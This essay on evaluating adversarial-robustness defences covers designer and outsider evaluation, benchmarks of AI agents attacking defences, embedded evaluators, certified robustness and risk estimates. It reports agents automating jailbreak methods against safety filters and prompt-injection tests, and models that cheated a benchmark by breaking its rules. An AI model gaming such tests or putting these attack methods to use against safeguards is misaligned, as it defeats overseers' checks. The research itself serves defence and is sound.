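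Designers often have to decide whether to include a weak attack in their tests. *APEX* (2026), a recent defence for agents, tried an automated attack tool on one standard test, found that it did little better than the original attacks, and left it out of the reported adaptive tests. The paper discloses this and warns that the finding applies only to that combination of attack and model. Leaving out a weak attack is reasonable, but an outsider whose success depended on breaking the defence would have had more reason to find out why the tool did badly and to improve it.

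Outsiders have biases too, since researchers who publish attacks gain when a defence fails. They may pick defences that look weak, as Uesato and colleagues did openly. But a bias towards breaking a defence does less harm to the evidence than a bias towards defending it, because a claimed break is easy to check, whereas nobody can check that a designer tried hard enough to break their own defence.

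Evtimov and colleagues accept the usual security rule that designers should not be solely responsible for evaluating their own system. Security experts disagree about who should help them. Some want designers to publish the system's details, so that many people can look for flaws and the designers cannot rely on secrecy. But publishing a neural network's parameters also lets real attackers compute its gradients, which makes their attacks much more efficient. Others prefer private audits, which avoid this problem but require the public to trust the auditor.

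### What outsiders need and how long they take

Outside evaluators can spend most of their time getting a defence to run. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times longer re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defences than evaluating them. At that ratio, a team with six weeks would have one week left for attacks.

Carlini and colleagues ask designers to supply:

- the full source code, with installation instructions that list every dependency
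- the trained model used in the original evaluation, not a similar one
- a one-line script that runs the complete defence on a given input

The script matters because designers usually write code to evaluate a whole test set quickly, while an attacker needs a simple, correct way to see what the defence does with one input.

Published code helps an evaluator only if they can run it. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 varied papers on image defences with public code. They spent up to a few hours on each paper and could run the defences from only 46. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures.

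Anyone can send prompts to a commercial language model without rebuilding it, so the effort goes into the attacks. In *your ai agent can be compromised youd never know*, the security firm Gray Swan describes a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

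The rate of new successes stayed roughly constant until the competition ended, so attackers would have found fewer weaknesses in the same models if it had been shorter. An evaluation of a language model should report the number of attackers and the hours they worked.

### Can AI agents replace the experts?

Software libraries supply standard attacks, but someone still has to adapt them to each defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether a language model can do this alone. The model receives the code of an image defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

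The benchmark has 75 defences. Of these, 24 come from a self-study course whose designers rewrote known defences to make them as easy to analyse as possible. The other 51 are the researchers' original code or other people's implementations. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models in the conference version. The table shows the percentage of defences that each attacker broke.

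| Attacker | Textbook-style defences | Real defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success against real defences.

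The agents followed the same steps as a human attacker, so the results also show where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run on an image in the required form. It obtained gradients for 22, carried out a single-step attack on 13, and succeeded with an iterated attack on 11. It failed on 20 defences at the first step, more than at any later step, and human evaluators also spend much of their time there. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

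In one case, the agent reached a calculation that had no gradient and made up a substitute that just summed the pixels. The code ran, but the substitute gave the attack no useful direction. An expert would have recognised that the attack was faulty.

Each attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4, so even an agent that often fails can be worth running first. These scores are probably out of date, because the benchmark's results page, Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

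Agents have since become much better at finding and fixing software flaws. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software security, reports that by November 2026 agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. That work requires reading large, untidy programs, which was the main obstacle in AutoAdvExBench. Newer agents likely also break more of the real defences, but their success with software flaws does not show how many more.

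*Claudini* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It gave agents a library of 33 published attack methods for language models and a script that scored any new method with a fixed amount of computation. The agents then repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it and used the result to improve the next one. They wrote the search programs that produce the attacking text, not the text itself.

The best new method got 80% of 40 held-out harmful requests past an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. A second set of methods, developed on unrelated models and an artificial task, also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best of these succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning.

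*Claudini* found little that was fundamentally new in these methods. The agents mostly combined parts of human-designed attacks and adjusted their settings, and they did far worse without the library. They also sometimes cheated. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of real improvements in one run, it used longer attack texts than the rules allowed and searched for lucky starting points. This improved its score on the practice request but not its success on the held-out requests. GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut, and the researchers had to tell it to stop.

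People therefore still chose the goal, set the limits, held back data for a fair test and noticed the cheating. The agents took over much of the optimisation, which was only one of the four skills. *Claudini* argues that withstanding such an agent should be the minimum requirement for any new defence. That requirement is sensible when an evaluator has the model's parameters and a reliable score, but meeting it does not show that the evaluator has assumed the right attacker.

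*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark with 21 scenarios, reports that AI attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first turn and between 8.3% and 19% over 15 rounds. Different attackers also found different weaknesses, and three together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore do better with several agents than with more attempts by one. Human attackers are still worth adding, since those in Nasr and colleagues' comparison broke scenarios that the automated search missed.

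### What embedded evaluators may attack and publish

Outside evaluators of commercial models depend on the developers for access, which rival companies have sometimes given each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* describes a 2025 exchange in which both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. A competitor has the skills and a motive to find flaws, but also a commercial interest in the result.

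In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff. This would spare evaluators much of the work of reconstructing a system from outside.

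Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already had a business partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would fund their own work.

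The right to publish was harder to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly supported editorial independence. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, unnamed sources said that in early October the companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports but would redact confidential information.

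On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

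Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. They will also have the computing power to run their own tests. They will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI says that all the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they do not mainly test how well its public products resist jailbreaks or prompt injections by outsiders.

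Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

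Better access does not solve the scientific problems either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested.

Evaluators who work inside a company also need its staff to be willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever their contracts allow.

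## What a failed attack shows and what a proof adds

When all of an evaluator's attacks on a model fail, the evaluator knows only that those searches found nothing. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it, and nobody can try every attack. A designer who concludes from failed attacks that a model is secure must therefore assume several things that the attacks did not test. A mathematical proof can replace one of those assumptions, but the others remain.

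### Four assumptions behind a passed evaluation

The conclusion that a model is secure follows from a failed attack only if:

1. the threat model covers the attackers the model will really face
2. the search would have found a damaging input if one existed
3. the evaluator tested the same system that people will use
4. nothing relevant changes after the test

A threat model can be too narrow even when the search for attacks within it is good. The digit classifier that nobody had broken within its limit on pixel changes still failed when Gilmer and colleagues drew a line across the digit. For image defences presented as general, Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and increasingly strong random noise.

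A search can also miss damaging inputs inside the limit. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine classes with the highest predicted probability. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that uses a different score to choose its nine targets from the top 100. It succeeded on more images than AutoAttack did for every RobustBench model in the comparison, so AutoAttack had counted some images as robust even though damaging versions existed within the limit.

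The tested system may differ from the deployed one because evaluators often test a model without the surrounding code. Evtimov and colleagues found that the vulnerabilities in deployed products were often in that code.

Systems also change after the test. Operators of intrusion detectors like the one Biggio and colleagues poisoned retrain them on recent traffic, so a good test result may not hold after the next retraining. An attacker's access can change too, for example if somebody steals the model's parameters.

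If a better attack method published a year later finds damaging inputs, those inputs already existed at the time of the test, and the original search was too weak to find them.

### How much a failed search lowers the odds

A failed search is more reassuring if the search usually finds weaknesses that exist. Suppose that 50 of 100 models like the one under test have an exploitable weakness. A search that detects 90% of the weak models exposes 45 of them and misses 5, which pass along with the 50 sound models. A model that passes therefore has a 5/55 chance of being weak, or about 9%.

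If 50 of 100 models are weak, a search that finds only 30% of weaknesses exposes 15 weak models and misses 35. The 50 sound models also pass, so the chance that a passing model is weak is 35/85, or 41%, which is not much lower than the designer's initial 50%.

If q is the chance of a weakness before the test and p is the share of weaknesses that the search finds, then

chance of a weakness after a failed search = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

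| Share of weaknesses the search finds | Chance left if it was 50% before | Chance left if it was 90% before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 30% | 41% | 86% |

These numbers are assumptions, but the right-hand column may better describe a new defence, because Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the defences they selected.

Running more searches helps if they fail for different reasons. Seven independent searches that each find 30% of weaknesses would together find about 92%, since 1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92. Seven versions of the same search might still find little more than 30%. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the Basic Iterative Method, an older gradient attack. It is nearly identical to projected gradient descent (PGD), except that PGD starts from a random point, so an evaluator who runs both learns little from the second.

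### Why evaluators rarely know how good their search is

To measure what share of weaknesses a search finds, an evaluator would need models whose weaknesses are all known. Defences that researchers have already broken are the nearest substitute, and testing an attack on them can show that the attack is faulty. But researchers know those weaknesses because earlier searches found them, so the sample favours weaknesses that are easy to find.

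A new defence may also lack the property that made an attack work on older ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tuned and tested all existing attacks, and their default settings, only on existing defences. A search that found 90% of the weaknesses in last year's models may find a much smaller share in this year's, particularly if the new design causes gradient masking.

Uesato and colleagues suggest reasoning about the search itself, for example by asking whether the attack would find the true worst case with unlimited time. An attack developed on a substitute model often would not, because even the most damaging input for the substitute may leave the real target unaffected. They also recommend building "transparent" models, for which some efficient attack comes close to the true worst-case error. With such a model, a designer can learn before deployment whether a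 rare but catastrophic failure is possible. Judging that a model is transparent still requires an argument about how the model and the attack work, and that argument may be wrong.

### Exact verification

A certificate avoids the question of how good the search was. For an image x with correct class y, it has to establish that

min over all x′ within the budget [ score of y at x′ − highest other score at x′ ] > 0

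An attack searches for an x′ that makes this difference negative. A verifier, a program that produces certificates, computes a lower bound on the difference that holds for every x′.

Many image networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An invented network with two such units shows how verification works. It has one input, x, which the attacker may set anywhere from −1 to 1. One unit outputs max(0, x) and the other outputs max(0, −x). The correct class leads by 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs.

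A quick method works out the range of each unit separately. Each output can reach 1, so the lead might fall to 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the method cannot certify the input. An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first unit outputs 0. The lead is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the correct class always leads and the network is robust on this input. The quick method fails because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which cannot happen.

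Splitting into cases is slow because each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. Fifty such units give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, and real networks have thousands of units. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that the problem is NP-hard and exact verifiers can take exponentially longer as networks grow. Modern verifiers use quick bounds to settle as many cases as possible and split only the rest. Even so, when Melis and colleagues ran a leading verifier on an adversarially trained network of only seven layers, it certified none of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit.

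### Networks built for easy proofs

Designers can train a network so that certifying it takes less computation. One common technique is to run the quick method during training and penalise the network when the resulting ranges are too wide. The network learns weights for which the quick method gives useful results, but it usually loses accuracy on ordinary images.

Other designers limit how fast a network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance d never changes the score by more than K × d, an input whose score is s from the threshold keeps its class within a distance of s/K. The calculation for spam filter B was a certificate of this kind. It used the filter's largest weight, 0.45, to prove that a message with a score of 3.5 needed at least eight changed words to change class.

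Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid K for a deep network, but that K is often far too large. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a K of 1,024, even if the network never stretches any distance that much. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep K at 1 by building the network from operations that cannot stretch distances. They trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters this way, while most earlier networks of the kind had at most 32 million.

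### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a classifier without analysing the network inside it. Other researchers had already proposed the technique with weaker guarantees. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Define a new, "smoothed" classifier. Its answer for an image is the class that the network returns most often when it sees noisy copies of that image.
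3. To certify an image, run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
4. Run it on another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often that class comes up. From the count, calculate a lower limit, p₁, on the true probability of that class.
5. Treat all other answers as one rival class with probability p₂ = 1 − p₁. If p₁ is 0.5 or less, give no certificate. Otherwise, return the class and the certified radius.

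The radius is the L2 (straight-line) distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28 standard deviations, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. Because the clouds overlap, the network's answers cannot differ completely between them. Cohen and colleagues found that the network most affected by a given change separates the classes with a flat boundary perpendicular to that change. For that network, the probability of the top class falls from 90% to 61% after a change of 0.5 and reaches 50% at 0.64. Any other network with the same probabilities on the original image does at least as well.

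Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest mistake is nearly the same as Cohen and colleagues' formula, but it is exact only for linear models. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a guarantee whatever network is used, because the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and not the network itself.

The method was the first to give useful certificates on full-size photographs. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%. A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one colour value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 3% each. Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

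### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one input. Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof about a set of test images does not extend to other images, which are the ones the designer cares about. The certified share of a test sample is still a good estimate of the share among similar images, but it does not prove what that share is.

A system can also calculate a certificate for each input it receives. If someone has altered the input by less than the certified radius, the certificate guarantees that the original would have received the same answer, though that answer may be wrong.

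The proof also holds only for the attack budget it covers. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified accuracy of 70.6% for L2 changes of up to 36/255. When an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 21.0%. This does not contradict the proof, because changes of that size across 3,072 colour values can reach an L2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about 12 times the certified budget.

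Smoothing certificates are also limited because they rely on sampling. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance that each certificate was wrong, which means up to ten wrong certificates on average in a test set of 10,000 images. More samples raise the certified radius only slowly. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same answer, the radius is just under four times σ.

The certified classifier may also differ from the one in use. Nobody can calculate the ideal smoothed classifier's exact answer, so a working system estimates it from a smaller sample, perhaps 100 copies, and declines to answer if the top two classes are too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by choosing a change that leaves two classes nearly tied. The working system would then often give no answer, even though the ideal classifier would still give the right one. A content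 filter that lets a picture through when it cannot decide would fail in this case despite its certificate.

Rounding can cause a similar mismatch when a proof assumes exact arithmetic but the computer works with a limited number of digits. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) cites research on "floating-point attacks", which exploit such rounding errors. The paper describes a certifier that has itself been formally verified, since an error in its program could produce false certificates.

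### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

An attack gives an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower limit. If an evaluator runs both on the same model with the same budget, the true figure must lie between them:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Melis and colleagues did this with pairs of networks. In each pair, they trained a "teacher" on attacked images, then a "student" of the same design to imitate the teacher while keeping its ranges narrow enough to certify. They attacked both networks with AutoAttack. The table gives percentages, and the last column can be calculated from the other three.

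| Network and largest change per colour value | Correct, unchanged | Correct under attack | Certified | Share of breakable images that the attack found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student, handwritten digits, 0.3 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 | At least 86 |
| Student, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | At least 77 |
| Student, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | At least 95 |
| Student, Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 | At least 75 |
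| Teacher, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | About 0 | At least 43 |

For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, the true robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%. AutoAttack broke 17.00% of all test images, and at most another 0.85% could be breakable, because the verifier certified the rest. AutoAttack therefore found at least 17.00/17.85 of the breakable images, or about 95%. This is one of the few cases where an evaluator can measure how good a search is.

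For the teacher, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99%. The gap may be this wide because the attack missed many damaging inputs, because the verifier failed to prove much that is true, or both. The verifier probably accounts for most of the gap, because it stopped without an answer on every image tried and adversarial training has a good record against stronger attacks. But the two numbers are not enough to confirm this. The 95% measured on the student doesn't apply to the teacher, because the student's training made it unusually easy to analyse.

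The teacher gets almost 20 percentage points more of the ordinary images right and did better under attack, but the student has a guaranteed minimum accuracy under attack. A designer choosing between them would have to decide how much that guarantee matters. If attacks are rare and mistakes are easy to correct, the teacher is probably the better choice.

### The best attacked and certified results on CIFAR-10

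The best results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 show how much requiring a proof still lowers accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that in July 2026, the most robust of RobustBench's 98 adversarially trained models in this category correctly classified 75.28% of images under AutoAttack and 93.6% of unchanged images. This model uses the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which removes small variations around the average from a trained network's internal features. Several defences that added similar steps later failed against attacks designed for them, so an attack designed for this model might lower the 75.28% figure.

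SortNet, a network that limits how fast its output can change, has the highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.39%, but it classifies only 54.84% of unchanged images correctly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks of this general type as the undisputed leaders at this budget.

The 35-point difference between 75.28% and 40.39% does not bracket anything, because the figures belong to different models.

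Accuracy on unchanged images also matters for security. Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack, which uses only ordinary images, would need about two attempts on average against SortNet and about 16 against the RobustBench leader. A proof about small changes does not protect against this attack.

### Proofs for language models

The methods that produced these certificates are hard to apply to language models. LipNeXt avoids attention, the operation that lets each word in a language model's input influence the others, because Hu and colleagues know of no simple way to limit how fast attention's output changes. Gaussian noise can be added to pixel values but not directly to words, which are discrete. Exact verification is already difficult for seven-layer image networks.

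A certificate also needs a precise budget and definition of failure, and jailbreak tests usually have neither. A designer might still prove something narrower, for example that a filter's verdict on a given prompt stays the same whichever five words an attacker replaces. Such a proof would not cover a sixth replacement or a rewritten prompt, and the unchanged verdict could still be wrong.

For agents, the design of the whole system can provide a guarantee that does not depend on the model's robustness. For example, in the defences that Nasr and colleagues left out of their study, an agent commits to a plan before reading untrusted text. Injected text may still corrupt the content that the planned steps handle.

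### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers also rely on failed attacks. Nobody has proved that the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 2001, is unbreakable. People trust it because researchers have studied it publicly for a quarter of a century and found no practical way to break it. Many cryptographic proofs also depend on failed attempts, because the proofs show that breaking a system would require solving a mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, for which nobody has found a fast method.

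Repeated failed attacks may not earn a machine learning model the trust they earn a cipher, because a cipher's designers make a much more exact claim. They state, for example, that without the key an attacker can do little better than try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The claim covers every message, including messages the attacker chooses, and a clearly faster method counts against the cipher even if it is still too slow to use. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness proofs fall short of such a claim because they apply only to specific examples.

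Machine learning also has a much lower standard of success than cryptography. Even the top model on RobustBench misclassifies about a quarter of test images under a standard attack. Cryptographers would consider a cipher broken if an attacker could read one message in four.

Machine learning researchers have also spread their effort much more thinly than cryptographers, who have concentrated on a few widely used ciphers. RobustBench's four categories contain 186 adversarially trained models, and researchers have probably tested most of them with little beyond the standard suite of attacks. The closest parallel to a well-studied cipher is adversarial training, which researchers have attacked repeatedly since 2017 without lowering the original CIFAR-10 result much. That record supports the method, but each new network trained with it still needs its own evaluation.

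## From attack results to risk estimates and legal duties

An attack success rate describes what happens once somebody attacks. A designer choosing a model to deploy also needs to know how often people will attack it and how much harm a successful attack does:

expected loss per input = share of inputs that are attacks × success rate × damage per success

Security evaluations measure only the second factor. This is easy to miss because machine learning researchers often call a model's worst-case error its "adversarial risk", even when they have estimated neither the likelihood of an attack nor the harm it would cause.

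### When the less robust model costs less

Suppose attacks on model A succeed 90% of the time and attacks on model B 40% of the time. Model B makes 0.5 percentage points more ordinary errors, which cost 20 each, so it costs an extra 0.005 × 20 = 0.10 per input. A successful attack does damage of 1,000. Leaving out the ordinary errors that both models make, the expected losses per input are:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Model A | Model B |
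| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 |

Model A is cheaper at the lower attack rate and model B at the higher one, although the attack success rate against each model is the same in both rows. Switching to B saves 500 per attack on average (half of 1,000), so B is cheaper once attacks exceed 0.10/500, or one input in 5,000. The designer therefore only needs to know whether the attack rate will be above or below that figure.

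The success rates are also uncertain, because a failed search may have missed an attack that works. If a better attack later succeeds against B 85% of the time, B saves only 50 per attack, and the break-even rate rises to one attack per 500 inputs. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, B would then cost 0.95 and A only 0.90. A designer who chose B based on the weaker evaluation would have paid for protection it did not provide.

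Multiplying averages can also mislead if some inputs are both easier to attack and more valuable. Suppose half the attacks on B could each do damage of 100 and the other half 1,900, which averages 1,000, and 40% of all attacks succeed. The average loss per attack is 40 if all the successes are in the low-damage half and 760 if they are all in the high-damage half, but multiplying the averages gives 400 in both cases. Attackers prefer valuable targets, so the designer should calculate the loss separately for each kind of target.

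Damage is often the hardest factor to price. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) separates the immediate impact of an attack, such as physical damage or stolen money, from later costs, such as lost customers and lawsuits. It also points out that machine learning researchers treat building a more robust model as almost the only way to lower risk. An organisation can also avoid a risk by not using a model for the task, transfer it (through insurance, for example), or accept it.

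### Attacks that succeed but get noticed

An altered image may fool the model and still fail because a person spots the change. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, therefore count an attack as damaging only if it fools the model and goes undetected. Both worked at neurocat, a Berlin company. Their method has three steps:

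1. Run several attacks on each test image and keep the smallest change that fools the model.
2. Estimate the chance that a change of that size goes unnoticed, from a curve that relates size to detection.
3. Average those chances over all the test images, counting zero wherever every attack failed.

Suppose the attacks fool the model on three of four images, and the changes to those three have a 90%, 70% and 20% chance of going unnoticed. The estimated probability of damage is then (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.45.

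The curve replaces the fixed perturbation budget, which in effect assumes that people never notice changes below the limit and always notice changes above it. Klemenc and Trittenbach argue that the curve depends on the application, not the model, so one set of tests with human observers could serve for every model a company considers for the same task. This holds only if the size of a change largely determines whether people notice it, and for images the usual norms are a poor measure of how noticeable a change is.

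Tests of the method used 200 CIFAR-10 images and four public models, one trained normally and three trained to resist attacks. The tests included three attacks with eight settings each.

| Model | Estimated probability of damage | Fooled at 2/255 | Fooled at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.76 | 70% | 100% |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% |
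| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% |

Whether Engstrom-Robust or Rice-Overfit looks safer depends on which of the two fixed budgets is used. The new measure gives a single ranking, but the two models' scores differ by only 0.01, which is probably too little to be meaningful with 200 images.

The experiment had no human observers. Klemenc and Trittenbach instead assumed that a change of a given size goes unnoticed as often as the four models, on average, withstand it. Each score therefore measures how a model compares with the group, and the four scores must average roughly one half (here 0.49) whether the models are fragile or robust. The 0.33 for Carmon-Semi is therefore not useful for calculating expected loss, as Klemenc and Trittenbach accept when they describe this version as a relative comparison. A company would first have to measure how often its own staff or users notice altered images.

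Even with real detection data, the method estimates the chance of damage per attempt. It leaves out how often anyone tries.

### Weighting scenarios by how likely they are

An earlier framework includes that missing factor. In Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, researchers from neurocat and Volkswagen ask the designer to list the situations a model will meet, give each a probability, and estimate the average damage from the model's mistakes in each. The total risk is the weighted sum:

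risk = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₙρₙ

Here ρᵢ is the average damage in situation i and αᵢ is its probability. Their motivating example is a self-driving car in a city with frequent fog and rain, where 0.1% of images contain a street sign altered by an attacker. They want the damage estimate to reflect the consequences of errors, since missing a pedestrian on the road is worse than missing one away from it.

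With invented figures for such a car, the weights matter enormously:

| Situation | Probability | Average damage per image | Contribution to risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear weather | 80% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Fog or rain | 19.9% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Attack | 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 |

Attacks contribute about a tenth of the total risk of 0.20. A plain average of the three damage figures would be 6.87, with 97% of it from attacks, and a designer who relied on it would put nearly all their effort into defending against attacks.

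Schwerdtner and colleagues tested 20 networks on CIFAR-10 that varied in depth, training data, loss function and defence. The tests covered changes in brightness and contrast, shadows, rotations, random noise, rain, fog and three standard attacks. Training on noisy, augmented or attacked images improved resistance to random noise and to attacks by similar amounts. Using guided complement entropy as the loss function improved resistance only to attacks.

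The study then combined the results for each network with a plain average and counted every change of class as equally harmful. This showed that the calculation is feasible, but did not test the probabilities or damage estimates that distinguish the framework. Six of the 20 networks also used defensive distillation, a defence that looks strong until the evaluator adapts the attack to it, so their scores under attack may overstate their robustness.

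The method stores the result for every combination of image and change. If designers are unsure how likely an attack is, they can revise its probability and recalculate the risk without running the model again.

### The argument that robust models cost too much

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued in 2025 that most companies should not build robust models yet. They start from a comparison that deliberately favours robustness. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and attacks never fool the robust model, which just makes its usual share of mistakes on those inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when

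z = A × p

where z is the accuracy it gives up, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network in Robey and colleagues' comparison gave up ten points, which would need attacks on more than 10% of inputs.

Raff and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs 50 times as much as an ordinary error, as in the example of models A and B, the accuracy worth giving up rises almost fiftyfold when attacks are rare. At one attack per 10,000 inputs, it rises from about 0.01 to 0.47 percentage points.

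Higher training costs are another drawback of making a model robust. Raff and colleagues estimate the extra computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. This seems high for standard adversarial training, where a ten-step attack on each example multiplies the computation by about eleven. The extra cost also matters less for a model that makes many predictions, because $100,000 spread over ten million predictions adds one cent to each.

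The researchers then rate how realistic nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge are for an average company, based on their own judgement rather than measurements. They consider only evasion by attackers with partial or minimal knowledge a realistic reason to build a robust model. An attacker with full access usually has an easier option, such as editing a patient's record instead of subtly altering the scan. They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical, although many of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed thought it would hurt them most. These views are compatible because an unlikely attack can still be the most damaging.

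For most companies, Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model:

- require a credit card or a security key before anyone can use it
- retrain regularly, so that attacks stop working
- attach a digital signature to each training example and its label, so that later tampering shows
- have experts check a random sample of predictions

Having experts check random inputs also gives an upper limit on the attack rate. If they check 15,000 inputs, can recognise any attack among them, and find none, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 5,000, the break-even point for models A and B.

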